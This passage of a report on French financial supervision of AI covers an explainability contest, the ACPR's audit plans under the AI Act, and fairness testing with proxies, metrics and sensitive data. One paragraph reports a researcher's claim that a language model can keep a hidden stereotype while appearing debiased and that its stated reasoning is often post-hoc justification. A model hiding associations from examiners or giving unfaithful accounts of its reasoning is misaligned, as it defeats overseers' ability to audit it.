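The teams were much less successful at working out how the lenders had made the models. Dupont concluded that identifying the type of algorithm from outside is extremely difficult. Box B held two random forests and a deliberate puzzle: one forest had extra training examples of people who defaulted without any earlier banking incident, so it gave less weight to past incidents. A team could have spotted the lower weight and then compared the other variables to rule out a difference in the models' structure, but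 nobody solved the puzzle in the time available. Few teams attempted the fairness question, and they neglected methods for finding poorly represented types of customer.

Dupont concluded that the number of input variables affected how hard a model was to explain more than the type of model did. A random forest tested from outside could be as hard to explain as a more complex model. Teams with ready-made commercial platforms worked fast but treated a model with eight variables like one with hundreds. Teams that wrote their own tools could adapt them to the case but didn't have time to give all nine models equal attention. The best explanations came from teams that combined data science, engineering and visual design. He therefore recommended that an audit team bring a range of methods and be ready to change its plan.

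The contest is limited evidence about auditing. It lasted only two days, and the juries rewarded innovation and presentation as well as technical work. Dupont gives no score for how closely each explanation matched the model, so we can't tell from the contest how often outside explanations are right. But the tasks the teams failed at are easy with inside access. An auditor with the files could see which type of algorithm was used and find the extra defaults in box B by counting records.

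Newer kinds of model may widen this gap. At the ACPR's July 2026 meeting with the industry, Jean-Michel Loubes, a research director at the French computer science institute Inria, argued that examiners of generative AI should measure a model's internal representations as well as its answers and its effect on later decisions. He said that training can remove a stereotype from a model's answers but leave the underlying association in place, hidden except on the points the examiner measures. He also warned that a language model's stated reasoning tends to be an after-the-fact justification. If he is right, testing such a model from outside is a poor substitute for inspecting it.

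### What the supervisor needs

Dupont and colleagues wanted the ACPR to develop its own tools, data and skills. Its tools would have to connect a challenger model to any bank's data and run any bank's model on the supervisor's test cases. That is awkward when, for example, some payment-monitoring models return a numerical score and others only low, medium or high risk. The data could come from public sources, regulatory reports and inspections, including those of foreign supervisors. A common format would make this easier, but Dupont and colleagues didn't want to force firms to use similar models, because variety makes it less likely that firms will all make the same mistake at once. Inspectors would also need training in data science.

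One respondent asked whether the supervisor's own models would have to be explainable. If an inspector's challenger model flagged payments the bank had passed, would the ACPR have to prove they were suspicious? It would probably have to give reasons, since a bank can't correct its system from an unexplained score.

The choice of audit method is somewhat urgent because the EU's AI Act classes two financial uses as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The rules for these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the ACPR, draft Commission guidelines exclude systems used only to set the interest rate on a loan and those meant mainly to detect fraud in lending. They cover loan insurance and personal pensions, but not insurance-based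 investments. Human involvement does not exempt a system, so a credit score that staff can overrule still counts. It is unclear whether the Act covers logistic regression, so the status of a hybrid like the consulting firm's is also uncertain.

The ACPR is preparing to supervise these systems, but the French Parliament has not yet confirmed that role. A government draft of September 2025 divided supervision among 17 authorities, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a legal commentary from early 2026, but the government then withdrew the designations from the bill it sent to Parliament. In July 2026 the ACPR nevertheless described its designation as part of a bill that Parliament had yet to approve. In September, Beau said that the ACPR would supervise the credit and insurance systems from December 2027, without mentioning that this depended on Parliament's approval. As of 3 December 2026,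 Parliament had still not adopted the earlier bill, and the government had just introduced another, with 52 articles on subjects that include the AI Act, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. The new bill is dated 25 November, according to the official file in Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*.

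The ACPR's preparations resemble the 2020 programme. It plans to collect information on firms' systems, rate their risks and decide which to examine first, while it develops an audit method with the industry. It held workshops on fairness with volunteer firms in 2025 and invited others to join workshops on explainability from summer 2026, based on systems already in use. It expects to publish a paper on explainability in late 2026 or early 2027. It can get technical help from other supervisors, research institutes and two state bodies that specialise in digital platforms and cyber-security. Olivier Fliche, Dupont's co-author in 2020, now heads the department responsible.

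The ACPR intends to use one method for both the AI Act and the older banking and insurance rules. The older rules already give it authority over any AI system that threatens a firm's soundness or its customers, including the many systems outside the two high-risk classes. The ACPR doesn't need the vote in Parliament to use this authority, but admitted in July 2026 that it was not yet doing so.

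## Checking a model for bias and unfair treatment

A model can be accurate, stable and well documented and still lead to unfair treatment. Dupont and colleagues point out that "bias" has two meanings. In statistics, it is roughly a measurable tendency of a model or estimate to err in one direction. In ethics and law, it means unfair or unequal treatment, and people can disagree about which differences are unfair and how much they matter.

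Statistical bias can lead to unfair treatment, but either can occur without the other. If a model overstates every applicant's chance of default by two percentage points, it is statistically biased but still ranks the applicants in the right order. An insurer's model may predict claims without systematic error and still set prices by a characteristic that insurers are not allowed to use, so an auditor who finds no statistical bias hasn't shown that the model is fair.

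The problem is older than machine learning. Economists have long studied redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve whole neighbourhoods. Dupont and his co-authors think that machine learning increases the risk, though it also offers new ways to detect and reduce it. They divide research on the subject into three stages:

1. Define which bias is a problem and choose a metric for it.
2. Find out how far the model reproduces or amplifies biases in the data.
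3. Reduce the bias where possible. Developers can change the data, for example by removing a variable or resampling the records. They can also change the algorithm, or correct the finished model's output so that it no longer depends on a sensitive variable.

Amplification, in the second stage, can happen even when the data contain no errors. Suppose a model's only input is which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and the groups default at rates of 5 and 6 percent. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5.5 percent, it approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second, although their risks differ by only one percentage point. Other biases come from wrongly labelled records or unrepresentative samples, which the authors consider the hardest to detect.

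In 2020, Dupont and colleagues found that financial firms had barely begun to check their AI models for bias. Firms concentrated on internal validation and regulatory compliance, analysed fairness no further than they had with traditional models, and tended to neglect the risk of reinforcing existing biases. Dupont and colleagues attributed this to the fact that the industry was inexperienced with AI and used it mainly in less critical processes, which carried little risk of unfairness.

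That explanation fits the credit scoring workshop poorly, even though the bank was still trying out its models. The paper describes how the bank measured accuracy and stability but doesn't compare how the models treated different groups. There was reason to compare them, since some models could not reach the bank's minimum Gini score for younger applicants. A model that separates good and bad payers less well among the young is likely to make more wrong decisions about them.

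### Hidden proxies in home insurance

The home insurance workshop shows why deleting forbidden variables isn't enough. The insurer's system predicted five things about a customer's home, using each prediction to help make the next: whether it was a house or an apartment, whether the customer owned it, how many rooms it had, whether to insure valuables, and when it was built. The first three predictions were right 90 percent of the time, counting a room total that was off by one as correct. The system's inputs were the customer's postal and email addresses, purchased data on the size and shape of buildings, and official statistics on the area, including home ownership and average household income.

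The rules on insurance pricing forbid the use of certain variables. Dupont and colleagues want insurers to keep these out of their models and to make sure that nobody could, in practice, infer them from the remaining variables. The second requirement is much harder to meet because other variables can act as proxies for the forbidden ones. A neighbourhood can indicate its residents' likely ethnic origin, and an email address often contains a name, which may suggest the customer's sex.

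Income raises a similar problem, because insurers must base their offers on need and not on ability to pay. A system that ticks the valuables option more often in rich neighbourhoods may be responding to customers' needs or to their ability to pay. The authors describe the same difficulty in insurance marketing, where an algorithm needs a lot of data to judge a customer's needs, and more data brings more hidden correlations with ability to pay. They don't report that the home insurance system in the workshop contained a proxy for ability to pay, or that anyone tested it for one.

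The ACPR has since taken a firmer position. In its July 2026 discussion paper on fairness, it calls the exclusion of sensitive variables "fairness through ignorance" (ACPR, 2026). This was long the dominant approach, but the ACPR now considers it largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct the missing information. Beau (2025) had already written in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* that banning protected variables was not enough. He also noted that home insurance falls outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the ACPR would have to deal with a system like the one in the workshop mainly under insurance law.

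Dupont and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals to check fairness but don't set out a procedure. The model never receives the customer's ethnic origin, so an examiner would have to change a suspected proxy for it. For example, the examiner could take one customer's record and substitute an address in an area with similar housing but a different population. The area's statistics would have to change too, or the record would describe a place that doesn't exist. If the quote changed, the examiner would check whether a legitimate factor, such as the age of the buildings, explained the difference. One pair of records would prove little, but hundreds could show whether the changes consistently disadvantaged one kind of neighbourhood.

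A more direct way to check the authors' second requirement is to train another model to predict the forbidden variable from the permitted ones. If it does no better than chance, the permitted variables probably reveal little about the forbidden one. If it does well, the insurer's model may or may not be using that information. The examiner needs the true value of the forbidden variable for at least a sample of customers. Explanations of the model can't replace such tests because, as Dupont and colleagues warn, they can look reassuring even when the model discriminates.

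### Choosing a metric

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and we know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay and approved | 560 (70%) | 420 (70%) |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default and approved | 40 (20%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| All approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Defaults among approved loans | 6.7% | 6.7% |

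Whether this model is fair depends on the metric. Statistical parity compares overall approval rates, and the model fails because it approves 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and the model passes because it approves 70 percent of them in both groups.

Comparing error rates gives a third result. The model makes the wrong decision for 28 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B, so group A fares worse on this measure. However, most of the difference arises because the bank refuses 30 percent of the good payers in each group, and good payers make up a larger share of group A.

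The bank can't easily satisfy both of the first two metrics. To match group A's overall approval rate, it would have to approve 150 more people from group B. If all 150 would repay, it would approve 95 percent of the good payers in group B but only 70 percent of those in group A. To make both rates equal across the two groups without changing its decisions on group A, it would have to give all 150 loans to people who would default. Defaults would then rise to 30 percent of group B's approved loans, which would harm both the borrowers and the bank.

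A data scientist can calculate these figures but can't decide which of them should be equal. Someone who thinks that group B's lower repayment rate results from past discrimination may favour statistical parity, since it would widen the group's access to credit. Someone who thinks fairness means treating equally reliable borrowers alike will prefer equality of opportunity.

Statistical parity is easier to measure than equality of opportunity. A bank can calculate statistical parity from its own decisions if it knows who belongs to each group. For equality of opportunity, it also has to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which it can only estimate.

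### Differences that reflect real risk

According to Dupont, some respondents to the 2020 consultation already used these metrics, as well as the Theil index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. Several checked the variables in every model for indirect discrimination before launch. To reduce bias, respondents mostly removed discriminatory data or resampled what they had. They had less experience correcting the models themselves, although some constrained the algorithm during training or adjusted the model's outputs afterwards.

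One respondent wanted regulators, preferably the ACPR and the CNIL (France's data protection authority) jointly, to define the fairness metrics. The same respondent accepted that no model can be entirely free of bias. The replies also included a proposal that firms submit an "algorithmic accountability report" before launching any high-risk use of AI, an idea taken from a US bill then in preparation.

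The ACPR was still collecting views on fairness six years later. Replies to its questionnaire, *Discussion paper “Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector” Consultation questionnaire* (2026), were due by 30 September 2026. In the French version, the ACPR (2026) asked which uses were most exposed to unfairness, from granting credit to collecting debts. It also asked for examples of firms, in or outside finance, that had set explicit fairness objectives. The second question suggests that the ACPR knew of few such firms among those it supervises.

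Several respondents in 2020 objected to routinely correcting bias. They said that some socio-economic differences reflect reality, and that removing them would make a model worse at telling good risks from bad. They distinguished predictive models from AI that deals with customers, such as a tool for advisers, and thought predictive models did not need correction as long as people understood which variables mattered and what they meant. Beau also notes that lenders and insurers normally segment customers to manage risk, but he gives this as a reason why fairness is technically difficult, not as a reason to leave models uncorrected.

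The objection is strong against statistical parity. In the example above, approval rates differ because repayment rates differ, and equalizing approval rates would mean either more bad loans or unequal treatment of good payers. The objection is weaker against equality of opportunity. If the bank approved only half of the good payers in group B, it would lose business by refusing many people who would have repaid. Even then, the cause might be less informative data on group B, so the bank would have to investigate before changing the model.

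Understanding the variables isn't enough to prevent bias either. A bank may know that address has a large effect on its scores without knowing how much of the effect comes from who lives there. Past records can also misrepresent the present. CNP Assurances, a large French insurer, writes in *Le risque algorithmique en finance* (2025) that the historical data behind financial AI is often biased or incomplete, and that it amplifies existing socio-economic biases. This is a company's opinion and not a test result, but it comes from the industry that the respondents were defending.

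### Testing without sensitive data

Respondents also said they could test for bias only on variables they held, such as age or nationality, and not on data that privacy law treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin or health. Dupont reports that this greatly limited what they could correct. A bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origin can't calculate even the simplest figure in the table above.

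The EU has since removed part of the legal obstacle. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems, meaning the firms that develop them, to use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this rule into a new Article 4a and widened it. The article now also covers firms that merely use a high-risk system, as well as the providers and users of other AI systems, so a home insurer could rely on it too. The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the firm must meet six conditions:

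- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It sets technical limits on re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see the data.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
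- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These limits broadly match what the EU's data protection authorities had recommended. In January 2026, they asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias and correct it, and they can already use the permission to prepare. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for anyone else to test. A bank that builds its own consumer credit model will therefore have to examine it for bias, whereas a home insurer may examine its model but the AI Act doesn't require it.

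Even with permission to use sensitive data, a bank that has never asked about ethnic origin would have to find customers willing to disclose it, and those who agree may not be typical. Two of the conditions could also make validation and audit harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a firm from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might then have to rely on the firm's own tests. The firm must also delete the data after correcting a bias, so it may have none left to test the next retrained version of the model.
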